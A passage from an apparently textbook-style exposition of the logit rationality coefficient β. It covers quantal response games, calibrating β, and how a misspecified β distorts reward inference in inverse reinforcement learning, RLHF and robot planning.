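Another chapter of the textbook, *Application: Some more extensions to the logit quantal response equilibrium model*, includes a game in which the choices contain no information about β. The data come from an experiment by Holt, Sahu and Smith. A defender chooses between high and low alert, and an attacker chooses whether to attack. Attacking costs c dollars. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

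| | Attacker waits | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High alert | 1, 1 | 1, 1 − c |
| Low alert | 4, 1 | −2, 7 − c |

When c = 3 and both players choose each action half the time, the defender's average payoff from low alert is (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1, the same as from high alert. The attacker's average payoff from attacking is (−2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 1, the same as from waiting. Neither player gains by favouring one action, so choosing each action half the time is the QRE at every β. When c = 1, the share of defenders on high alert in the QRE rises from 62 per cent at β = 0.5 to 80 per cent at β = 2.

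Each pair of participants played 30 rounds at a single attack cost. A researcher who fits a hierarchical model and assumes that a dollar is always worth the same will get an estimate of β with an interval for every participant, including those who faced c = 3. But the estimates for these participants just match the population distribution, which she learned from the participants who faced c = 1 or c = 5. If she analysed only the pairs with c = 3, the posterior would be identical to the prior, however many rounds they played.

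Adding risk aversion makes the choices at c = 3 informative. With the utility function (1 − exp(−rx)) ÷ r and r = 0.3, the share of attackers who wait rises from 60 per cent at β = 0.3 to 73 per cent at β = 1. However, the researcher also has to estimate r, and what she learns about β from these choices depends on that estimate.

A researcher can compare the posterior with the prior to see whether the data have contributed anything. In the experiment behind Bland's other chapter, participants played two games at once against the same opponent and earned the sum of the payoffs. One of his models assumes that people treat the two games as a single large game, with utility equal to earnings raised to some power. The prior for this power had a standard deviation of 1.08 and the posterior had one of 1.48, so the choices had not made the power any more certain. This happened because the fitted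 β was so low that the model predicted each of the four combinations of actions about 25 per cent of the time. When people choose almost at random, the shape of their utility function hardly affects their choices.

### Calibration and transfer

When the payoffs are unknown, the researcher has to obtain β from another source. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the parameters behind a decision into those the researcher fixes by assumption and those she infers from behaviour. In calibration, she first fixes the known payoffs of one task and infers β, then fixes β at that value to infer the payoffs of the task of interest.

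For example, participants choose between two piles of coins and keep the one they pick. When the piles differ by one dollar, they take the larger one 80 per cent of the time, so β is 1.39 per dollar. The same people then choose between a window seat and an aisle seat at the same price, and take the window seat two thirds of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 0.69, and dividing by 1.39 gives 0.50, so they value the window seat at 50 cents more than the aisle seat.

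The β estimated from coins may not apply to seats, because people's errors in the coin task come from miscounting, which plays no part in choosing a seat. If people choose seats with twice the β they had for coins, the true difference in value between the seats is 25 cents, half of what the coin β implies. The researcher can test whether the coin β applies by discounting some seats by a known amount. If the discount changes people's choices more than the coin β predicts, she should use the β estimated from the discounted seats instead.

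Calibration can also allow for differences between questions. Companies that train chatbots pay annotators to say which of two texts is better, and the same annotator may judge short texts reliably and long ones carelessly. Suppose the researcher includes test pairs with a known quality gap of 1. An annotator picks the better text in 90 per cent of the short pairs and 75 per cent of the long pairs, so her β is 2.2 for short texts and 1.1 for long ones. If she then picks the same text 75 per cent of the time in a pair whose quality gap is unknown, the estimated gap is 0.5 if the texts are short and 1.0 if they are long. Using a single β for all questions would make the two gaps look equal.

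A model in which β varies between questions needs either test pairs or an assumption about how β changes with something observable, such as length. If each question had its own unrestricted β, the choices would again determine only the product of β and the gap for that question.

### Updating β as choices arrive

Some systems, including robots that move around people, need to update their estimate of β after each action they observe. A Bayes filter does this with a short list of candidate values. It starts with a probability for each candidate, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that value of β, and rescales the results to sum to one.

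Suppose the coefficient is either 0.5 or 3, with equal prior probability, and the person picks the worse of two options whose payoffs differ by 1.

| Candidate β | Prior | Probability of the observed choice | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.189 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.11 |

One mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about 8, and one correct choice multiplies them by 0.65, so it takes five correct choices to cancel out one mistake.

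This version assumes that β never changes, so it adapts slowly when somebody becomes tired or distracted. After 20 correct choices, the person would have to make five mistakes in a row before the lower value became more probable. The usual remedy is to assume that β may switch between choices. With a 5 per cent chance of a switch each time, the probability of the lower value never falls below about 13 per cent during a long run of correct choices, and the next mistake raises it to 54 per cent. The disadvantage is that a careful person will briefly appear careless after a single mistake.

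The filter can also assign nearly all the probability to a wrong value. If the person's β is really 1.2, both candidates are wrong, but 0.5 fits slightly better than 3. After 100 choices with a gap of 1, the probability assigned to 0.5 will typically be above 99.9 per cent. Adding candidates reduces this error and takes little computation when β is the only unknown. If the person's goal is also unknown, the filter has to keep a probability for every combination of goal and β.

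### Whether β belongs to the person

Calibration assumes that a person's β stays the same when the task changes. When Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled their datasets, they made the related assumption that each parameter had a single true value across all the games. Under that assumption, their 2012 analysis gave a narrow 99 per cent interval of 0.51 to 0.59 for the average number of thinking steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. But the median estimate from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data alone was 1.43, although that dataset was small and its estimate much less precise.

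Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on a much larger scale. They recruited 4,900 people online in the United States, and 4,673 completed the experiment. Those who completed it each played 20 different games with two actions per player and received no feedback between games. This produced 93,460 choices in 2,416 games, counting the two roles in a game separately. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 cents.

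Zhu and colleagues started with a model of risk-averse level-2 players who choose by the logit rule and may be wrong about how noisy other players' choices are. They then let a neural network set some of the parameters according to each game's payoffs. The table shows how well the models predicted choices in games that had not been used to fit them. Random choice scores 0, and a neural network that predicts choices directly scores 100.

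| What varies from game to game | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 86 |
| players' β | 94 |
| players' β and the β they expect of others | 96 |
| both of these and the mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 97 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting β vary. Letting the mixture of levels vary too seems to add little on this scale, but it made a clear difference in a second experiment with 500 new games, where the mean squared error was 0.0081, compared with 0.0102 for the best level-2 model. The neural network's error was 0.0073. Both noise and depth of reasoning therefore seem to depend on the game.

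Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation in β to the difficulty of the games. People chose more noisily when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find and when their own payoffs varied more. They chose less noisily when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs. An index built from such features explained a third of the variation in β. The index correlated with response times in both experiments (0.21 in the first and 0.23 in the second) and, in the second, with how unsure people said they were (0.24).

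These correlations support the explanation, but they are modest, and some of the features may affect β for other reasons. If people judge payoffs relative to the range on offer, as in Wilcox's contextual utility, β per cent will fall when the payoffs are more spread out, even if people take just as much care. People also appeared noisier when their own largest payoff exceeded the other player's by more, possibly because some of them care about fairness, which the model leaves out of their payoffs.

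The study compares games rather than people, so it doesn't rule out stable differences between individuals. If some people are more careful than others in every game, a calibration task could identify them but not predict their β in a new task. A hierarchical model can allow for this by making log β the sum of a person effect and a task effect. To estimate the effect of a new task, the researcher still needs data from that task or very similar ones.

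### Simulating, refitting and comparing

Before collecting data, the researcher can check her design with a parameter-recovery study, fitting the model to choices simulated with a known β. For ten choices with a gap of 1, 11 per cent of simulated people with β = 1.39 would make no mistake and get an infinite estimate, while another 27 per cent would make one mistake and get an estimate of 2.20. Among those with β = 3, 62 per cent would get an infinite estimate. She can then add choices or reduce the gap, and simulate again. If she also wants to choose between models, she should simulate players from each of them, as Healy and Park recommend.

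After fitting the model to real data, the analyst simulates again, this time from the fitted model, and compares the simulated choices with the real ones. They may differ even when the estimate of β is precise. In Bland's experiment with two simultaneous games, a model in which people treat the games separately gave a β of 2.28 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.41. In one treatment, that model predicted that people would choose the safe action in both games about 25 per cent of the time, but they did so 42 per cent of the time.

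The comparison should include payoff gaps and tasks that she did not use to estimate β. If she estimated a β of 1.39 from choices with a gap of 1, the logit rule predicts that the same people will take the better option 94 per cent of the time when the gap is 2. If they take it only 85 per cent of the time, either their errors don't follow the logit rule or their β is lower for the larger gap. Either way, she should not use 1.39 to predict choices with larger gaps.

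## What a wrong coefficient does to inferred preferences

A researcher who wants to know what people value but cannot estimate β has to assume a number for it, and many studies use 1. Whether a wrong number does any harm depends on how she uses the inferred values.

Suppose a person picks A over B 80 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.39, so the inferred gap in value between A and B is 1.39 if the researcher assumes β = 1 and 0.69 if she assumes β = 2. Either way, she infers that the person prefers A. But if A costs 1 more to provide than B, in the same units as the gap, she should provide A if the gap is 1.39 and B if it is 0.69. If she assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, she provides A and loses 0.31, because she spends 1 on an improvement worth 0.69. If she assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, she provides B and loses 0.39, because she saves 1 but gives up 1.39.

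### When the ranking survives

If β is wrong by a constant factor, every inferred gap between options is wrong by the same factor, so the order of the options doesn't change. The order of gambles between them doesn't change either, because their average payoffs are scaled by that factor too.

This also holds for tasks with many steps, such as driving a route. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about a person's behaviour leave the inferred reward usable. They count an inferred reward as usable if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, and they proved that two reward functions do this exactly when one can turn into the other through three kinds of change:

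- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting
- shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

A model of behaviour is then robust to a mistake exactly when the mistake amounts to a combination of these changes. A constant error in β only rescales the rewards, so the model is robust to it.

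The theorem assumes the researcher has enough data to know the person's whole policy. The argument about β also assumes that β is the same in every situation. If a driver is careful in town and careless on the motorway, no single factor makes her behaviour match that of a driver with a constant β, so the inferred trade-off between town and motorway driving can be wrong.

### When pooling or a prior reverses it

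Combining choices from people with different coefficients can reverse a ranking. Suppose Carla and Dan, who have the same tastes in films, have β values of 2 and 1. Carla's log-odds for film A over film B are 2, and dividing by her β gives a gap of 1. Dan prefers film C to film B 82 per cent of the time, so his log-odds and the gap are both 1.5. Film C is therefore better than film A. A researcher who assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of 2 and 1.5, and concludes that A is better. More choices of the same kind would make the researcher more certain of this wrong conclusion.

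This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from annotators' comparisons to score a chatbot's replies. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same preference mechanism, although they may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *PEBS* (2026) describes a similar problem with ratings from 0 to 100. Annotators use the scale differently, so a model that pools their ratings fits an average annotator who may not resemble any real one.

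One remedy is to estimate the coefficients together with the rewards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes β a function of contextual information and alternates between updating the reward model and updating the model of β. It also calculates confidence bounds for the rewards. This method would correct the error about the films if the contextual information distinguished Carla from Dan, but otherwise it would still give them the same β.

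If the assumed β is too low, a prior that limits the size of rewards can also erase the ranking of options. Suppose the researcher assumes that no option is better than a standard one by more than 1. Option A is better by 0.8 and option B by 0.6, and the person's β is 4, so the log-odds of choosing them over the standard option are 3.2 and 2.4. If the researcher assumes β = 2, these log-odds imply gaps of 1.6 and 1.2. Both exceed her limit, so her best estimate is 1 for each, and she can't tell which option is better.

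### Overestimating and underestimating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared a default β of 1 with a β fitted to each kind of feedback. Their simulated people moved around small grids and gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or choosing when to stop a robot along its route. The inference method chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues first collected five pieces of feedback under each of four known reward functions. They then used five new pieces to infer an unknown reward, and measured the regret from acting on the inferred reward.

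When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues advise researchers to choose a low value when they are unsure.

Overestimating β can lead a researcher to read too much into mistakes. Suppose A is either better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and she initially thinks it is nine times as likely to be worse. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by exp(β). After two choices of A, the odds are 0.8 to 1 if she assumes β = 1, and 6 to 1 if she assumes β = 2. If both choices were careless mistakes, assuming the higher β has led her to a confident wrong conclusion.

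Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is safe when the person always chooses the best option, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any assumed β. But the true reward does not always have the highest likelihood. Suppose one candidate reward function puts a gap of 1 between the best option and the alternative, and another puts a gap of 3. The larger gap makes choosing the best option more probable at every β above zero, even if the true gap is 1.

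The advice to choose a low β also depends on what the researcher wants to do. In the example with a cost of 1, underestimating β made A look twice as valuable as it was, so she overspent. In the example with a limit on rewards, the same error hid the difference between two options. A low β is safer when there is little data and the main danger is overconfidence, as in these simulations.

A default β can also be too high for one kind of feedback and too low for another. In one of their simulations, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. Suppose each is a choice between two options whose rewards differ by 1, and we don't know which is better. With these values, a demonstration should multiply the odds that the chosen option is better by 1.1, and a comparison should multiply them by about 22,000. At the default β of 1, each multiplies them by 2.7, so two careless demonstrations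 outweigh a nearly infallible comparison that contradicts them.

The wrong β can also lead a researcher to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are highly rational, but less informative when people are very noisy, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy person who can demonstrate any route will often pick one that reveals little about her goals, whereas a researcher asking for a comparison can choose two routes so that either answer is useful. Using the correct β to choose the questions was especially important when β was much higher for comparisons than for demonstrations.

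They also tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made good demonstrations hard to give. The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations and no worse for comparisons, where people were already close to perfect. The benefit was especially large when the program chose which kind of feedback to ask for. The study was very small, and the participants worked towards rewards set by the researchers, so it shows little about people who pursue their own goals.

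According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards still require the designer to specify β. The paper simulated people at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and ran its own method on each with all four values of β. As in the earlier work, slightly underestimating β appeared to be better than overestimating it. The choice of β also explained more of the variation in results as the amount of data increased, so more data did not make up for a wrong value.

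### Biased people treated as noisy

So far the person has followed the logit rule at some β. If she is biased instead, every value of β may be wrong.

Suppose a person can take a nearby reward of 1 or walk further for one that is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 4. She is short-sighted and always takes the nearby reward, so her choice is no evidence of what the distant one is worth. A researcher who assumes the logit rule will still infer that the distant reward is probably small. We can score the researcher's conclusion by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, where lower is better.

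| Assumed β | Probability given to a distant reward of 0.5 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 15 |
| 1 | 93% | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.70 |
| choice ignored | 50% | 0.69 |

Lowering β limits the damage, but the best it can do is make the researcher ignore the choice.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same kind of damage in simulations. The simulated people had eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, several forms of short-sightedness, optimism, and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They acted in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. When biased people were treated as merely noisy, with β = 10, inference was often worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The table suggests that the high β accounts for part of this, because it makes wrong conclusions very confident.

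They also found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the researcher models it correctly. A perfectly rational person always picks A over B, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10, so her choices show only which she prefers. A noisy person picks B more often when the gap is small, so the researcher can estimate the gap from how often she picks B. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested improved inference at some setting, and the exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

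In a simulated driving task, how much a driver's behaviour revealed about her preferences depended on how far ahead she planned. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, so a researcher with no data has a log loss of 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.383, because she merged between two cars under all four reward functions. Watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690, because she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise.

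To benefit from this, the researcher has to know how the person is biased. Chan and colleagues report that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often led to much better inference than assuming noise. Even a somewhat wrong model of short-sightedness did better than none. These results come from simulations, where the true bias is known. Identifying a real person's bias is a separate problem.

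Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β can stand in for a model of the bias. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Optimists' fitted β varied widely between reward functions, so a value from the calibration task did not apply to other tasks. Even a stable β and a close fit did not guarantee that the reward could be inferred. The logit rule described extremely short-sighted people well, but their behaviour was about equally consistent with nearly all the candidate rewards, so the researcher could not tell which was true.

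People may also fail to notice an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who sees only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. An observer who thinks she also saw the cheap, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. A higher assumed β makes this inference stronger.

Wrong assumptions about the available options do not always make plans worse on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from a short list and a long one. If assuming the long list when she saw the short one leads to a worse plan, the opposite mistake leads to a plan that is better by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if both mistakes are equally likely. But the theorem doesn't apply to the shopper, who would have chosen differently if she had seen both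 packs. In the most extreme cases of that kind, the observer's inference moves strongly towards the opposite of the person's true preferences.

### How large the error can become

No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

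The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how much power to give an engine. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every situation and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

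The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. For example, if she used 0.3172 units of power, the proof makes exactly that amount much more likely under her true reward. The change is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but the likelihood depends only on the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since her peculiarities would have to match the dataset exactly.

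The encouraging result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters. The bound requires two conditions:

- Only one reward fits the data best.
- The logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. This means that it curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

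The second condition rules out a person who becomes less likely to choose chocolate as its value rises and then more likely again as it rises further.

Suppose the person who picks A 80 per cent of the time has a true β of 2, but the researcher assumes 1. The true gap is 0.69, and at that gap the researcher's model predicts that she picks A 67 per cent of the time. The divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities is 0.044. If the possible gaps range up to 1.39, c is 0.16, so the bound on the squared error is 0.55. Although the divergence is small, the researcher infers a gap of 1.39, twice the true one, which gives a squared error of 0.48.

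The bound becomes weak when c is small. For the logit rule with two options, c is the smallest value of β² × P × (1 − P). At β = 1, the multiplier 2 ÷ c is 44 if gaps can be as large as 3, and about 800 if they can be as large as 6. The bound is on the squared error, so a researcher has to reduce the divergence to a quarter to halve the error it allows.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They also recorded ten real players and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour. But each task had only one unknown number, such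 as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments did not test whether small errors can distort the trade-offs between several goals.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to both conditions and to the measure of error. Usually many rewards fit the data equally well, and nobody has shown that strong concavity normally holds. The squared distance between two rewards is also a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on one instead of the other. Doubling a reward can take it far from the original without changing any decision, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two rank everything in opposite order.

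Their own measure removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, then rescales both rewards to the same size. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, so a constant error in β counts as no error. Even with this more lenient measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

A person with a low β shows how both papers can be right. Suppose A is worth 2 dollars more to her than B, and her β is 0.01 per dollar. She should pick A 50.5 per cent of the time. If a slight habit of taking the option on the right lowers this to 49.5 per cent, a researcher who knows her β but not her habit will infer that B is worth 2 dollars more. At β = 1, the same drop of one percentage point would lower the inferred gap only from 2 dollars to about 1.90. Hong and colleagues' bound allows for the reversal because its multiplier is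 80,000 at β = 0.01. Multiplying this by the divergence of 0.0002 gives a squared error of 16, the square of the 4-dollar difference between the true and inferred gaps.

### Estimating values from play in games

In games, the researcher also has to make assumptions about players' reasoning. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, tested how such assumptions affect estimates of what players want. Online participants played 24 games with three actions and payoffs between 0 and 100. Chui and colleagues then rewrote every payoff as some units of an imaginary good plus a payment. If a unit is worth 5, for example, a payoff of 60 might become 3 units and a payment of 45. The estimation method was given the units and the payments, and inferred the value of a unit from people's choices.

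When Chui and colleagues set the payments to zero, nothing fixed the scale, and the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten. The table shows the average errors with payments. In some models, level-0 players choose at random. In others, they follow simple rules, such as favouring the action with the highest possible payoff or the best worst-case payoff, so their choices also provide information about the value.

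| Model | Error, true value 5 | Error, true value 20 | Error, true value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| QRE with random level-0 players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, random level 0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| QRE with rule-following level-0 players | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, rule-following level 0 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
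| Rule-following level-0 players only | 13% | 12% | 12% |

The first row shows the effect of setting β much too high, because Chui and colleagues approximated Nash equilibrium using the logit rule with β = 100. Under a model that allows for almost no mistakes, mistakes count as evidence of a different value. The rows with rule-following players suggest that the assumption about level 0 matters more than the choice between equilibrium and levels of reasoning.

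The very large errors in the column for a value of 5 need some caution, because the differences between columns probably come from the numerical search, for instance from limits on the values it could try. Chui and colleagues drew the units from a range that shrinks as the value rises, so a 10 per cent error in the value changes the payoffs by similar amounts whether the value is 5 or 80. A method that always found the best fit should therefore have about the same percentage error in every column. The two models that combine strategic players with rule-following ones still did best in every column, and they also predicted players' average earnings in new games better. At a true value of 80, their errors were 7 and 8 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Nash equilibrium.

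### Setting β for each comparison

If people are biased in some comparisons but not in others, a researcher might lower β only where she suspects a bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose this for training chatbots. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is then

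β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D))).

In the main experiment, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.40, so β drops sharply, from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The experiment used two collections of questions that tend to provoke biased answers, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. It kept one correct answer and one biased answer for each question. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and a chatbot was trained on their preferences. On the larger collection, the chatbot answered 42.4 per cent of questions correctly before training. Training with β = 1 reduced this to 1.8 per cent, while training with the variable β raised it to 67.6 per cent. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better than β = 1.

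We can see why from a single question with three biased labels and one correct label. When both answers have the same score, each label moves the scores towards its own answer in proportion to its β. So the correct answer gets the higher score only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label, as it does when the correct label has a β of 0.95 and the biased labels have 0.05. If all four labels share a fixed β, the biased answer gets the higher score, as it would in a vote.

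The same reasoning explains another result on the smaller collection. When β depended on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, rather than on which answer the annotator chose, 9.4 per cent of answers were correct, about the same as with a fixed β. All four labels on a question then had the same β, so the biased labels still outweighed the correct ones. A version that used only the judgement about the chosen answer reached 54.6 per cent.

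This method therefore discounts biased choices but does not correct them. Since β always stays above zero, a biased choice still counts slightly in favour of the biased answer. If all four annotators had chosen the biased answer, it would win however low their β. A method that corrected the bias would use a model of how it distorts choices to infer what the annotators wanted, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations. Because the switch is so sharp, deleting the flagged comparisons would probably give similar results. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so we cannot tell whether it works better than deleting those comparisons.

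Most of the new information comes from the judge. Each question has one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that can tell which answer is more biased also identifies the correct one. On the larger collection, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to reverse the judge's scores where it tended to be wrong, after which it was right for 82.2 per cent of pairs. Compared with training with a fixed β, the method improved the chatbot's answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge's accuracy exceeded 85 per cent, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where it was below 55 per cent.

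Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the resulting values of β still helped more than they hurt at an accuracy of 57 per cent. But they only recalculated β, without retraining the chatbot. With three biased labels for every correct one, a small average advantage in β may not be enough to change the outcome.

There is often no independent way to check what someone prefers. A person who takes a sure 5 dollars over a gamble with a higher average payoff may be making a mistake, or she may dislike risk. A judge that flags her choice as a bias has made what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Researchers working with real annotators could give them more time to reconsider the flagged comparisons and count how often they change their minds.

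## What a wrong coefficient does to plans built on predictions of people

Even if we know what a person wants, we need β to predict how reliably she will act on it. Suppose a self-driving car can either merge in front of another driver or wait. Waiting has a utility of −1 for the car. Merging has a utility of 0 if the other driver yields and −100 if she doesn't. Her own utility is 2 higher if she yields, so under the logit rule she fails to yield with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2β)).

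| β | Chance that she fails to yield | Expected cost of merging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9 | wait |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8 | wait |
| 2.3 | 1.0% | 1.0 | either |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.25 | merge |

If the car's software uses β = 3 when the true value is 1, the car merges at an expected loss of 11.9 instead of waiting at a loss of 1, so the error adds 10.9. If the software uses β = 1 when the true value is 3, the car waits unnecessarily, which adds only 0.75. Overestimating β therefore adds about 15 times as much loss as underestimating it.

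Because of this asymmetry, the car should not plan with an average β. Suppose β is 3 with 90 per cent probability and 1 with 10 per cent probability. The average chance that the driver fails to yield is then 1.4 per cent, and the car should wait. If it planned with the average β of 2.8, it would merge, because 2.8 is above the switching point of 2.3. It should merge only if the probability that β is 1 is below about 6 per cent.

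A wrong β does no harm here if the designers estimated it together with the payoff gap from the same driver's behaviour in similar situations, because the prediction depends only on the product of the two. It can do harm if they combine a payoff gap from one source with a β from another.

### A low β as a sign that the model is wrong

The calculation also assumes that yielding is better for the other driver. Suppose she is rushing to a hospital, so that not yielding is better for her by 1, and that she is careful, with β = 3. She will yield only 5 per cent of the time. If the software still assumes that yielding is better for her by 2, the best fit among values of zero or more is β = 0, which describes her as choosing completely at random when she is reliably pursuing a goal the software doesn't account for.

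In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as model confidence, a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains a person's movements. They plan flights for a small quadcopter in a room where somebody is walking, using a model that assumes the person takes the shortest route to a known goal. With β = 10 per metre, a step that lengthens the route by half a metre is about 150 times less likely than a direct step. With β = 0.05, the two steps are almost equally likely.

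After each observed step, a Bayes filter updates the probabilities of about ten values of β. The program then predicts where the person could be at each future moment and rejects any point on the flight path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. It uses the risk at the most dangerous moment as its estimate of the risk of the whole flight. This underestimates the total risk, but the program keeps replanning as new observations arrive.

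Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them with a simulated quadcopter. They compared the inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

| Setting | Distance from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about | larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | shorter with inferred β |
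| Walk that ends at an unknown goal | similar for all three | several seconds shorter with inferred β |

As one would expect, the quadcopter with β fixed at 10 flew too close to people who were walking round the spill. More surprisingly, the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 also came closer than the one with the inferred β. This may be because a low β spreads the prediction in all directions and so puts less probability on the path the person is actually taking. Both fixed values were extreme, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-chosen value between them would have done as well as the inferred one. The walkers were also recorded, so they couldn't react to the quadcopter.

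Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to a neural network that predicts how cars will move. Their β divides the variance of the predicted steering and acceleration instead of multiplying a payoff. Setting β = 1 leaves the network's prediction unchanged, and β = 0.03, the lowest value they used, makes its spread almost six times as wide.

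In one simulated scene, a driver makes a U-turn from the far right lane. With the unadjusted predictions, the self-driving car detected the danger 10 metres before the stop line and crashed, but with the adjusted ones it detected the danger at 52 metres and stopped in time. Nakamura and Bansal picked two scenes in which they expected the network to predict badly, and chose the lowest β by hand so that the car was safe in both. We can't tell from two such scenes how often the method would make a car brake unnecessarily.

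### Corrections that no known goal explains

When a robot learns its task from people, a low β can also indicate that its list of possible goals is incomplete. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot's possible goals are weighted combinations of moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. The program keeps a probability for every combination of goal and β, and each goal's weight vector has a fixed length of 1.

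Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide the robot arm to show it what to do. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β for the right goal. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, a goal that was not on the robot's list, β was low for every goal on the list and none stood out.

Two other tests were less successful. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the program inferred with a high β that they cared about the laptop. A high β therefore doesn't guarantee that the inferred goal is right. In the other test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and they mostly lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's definition of this goal favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration then left the goal unclear, although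 all twelve together identified it. The goal was on the list, so a low β doesn't guarantee that the true goal is missing.

People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. The program then has to respond immediately, so it uses a shortcut. It works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and estimates

β = k ÷ (2 × c × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²)),

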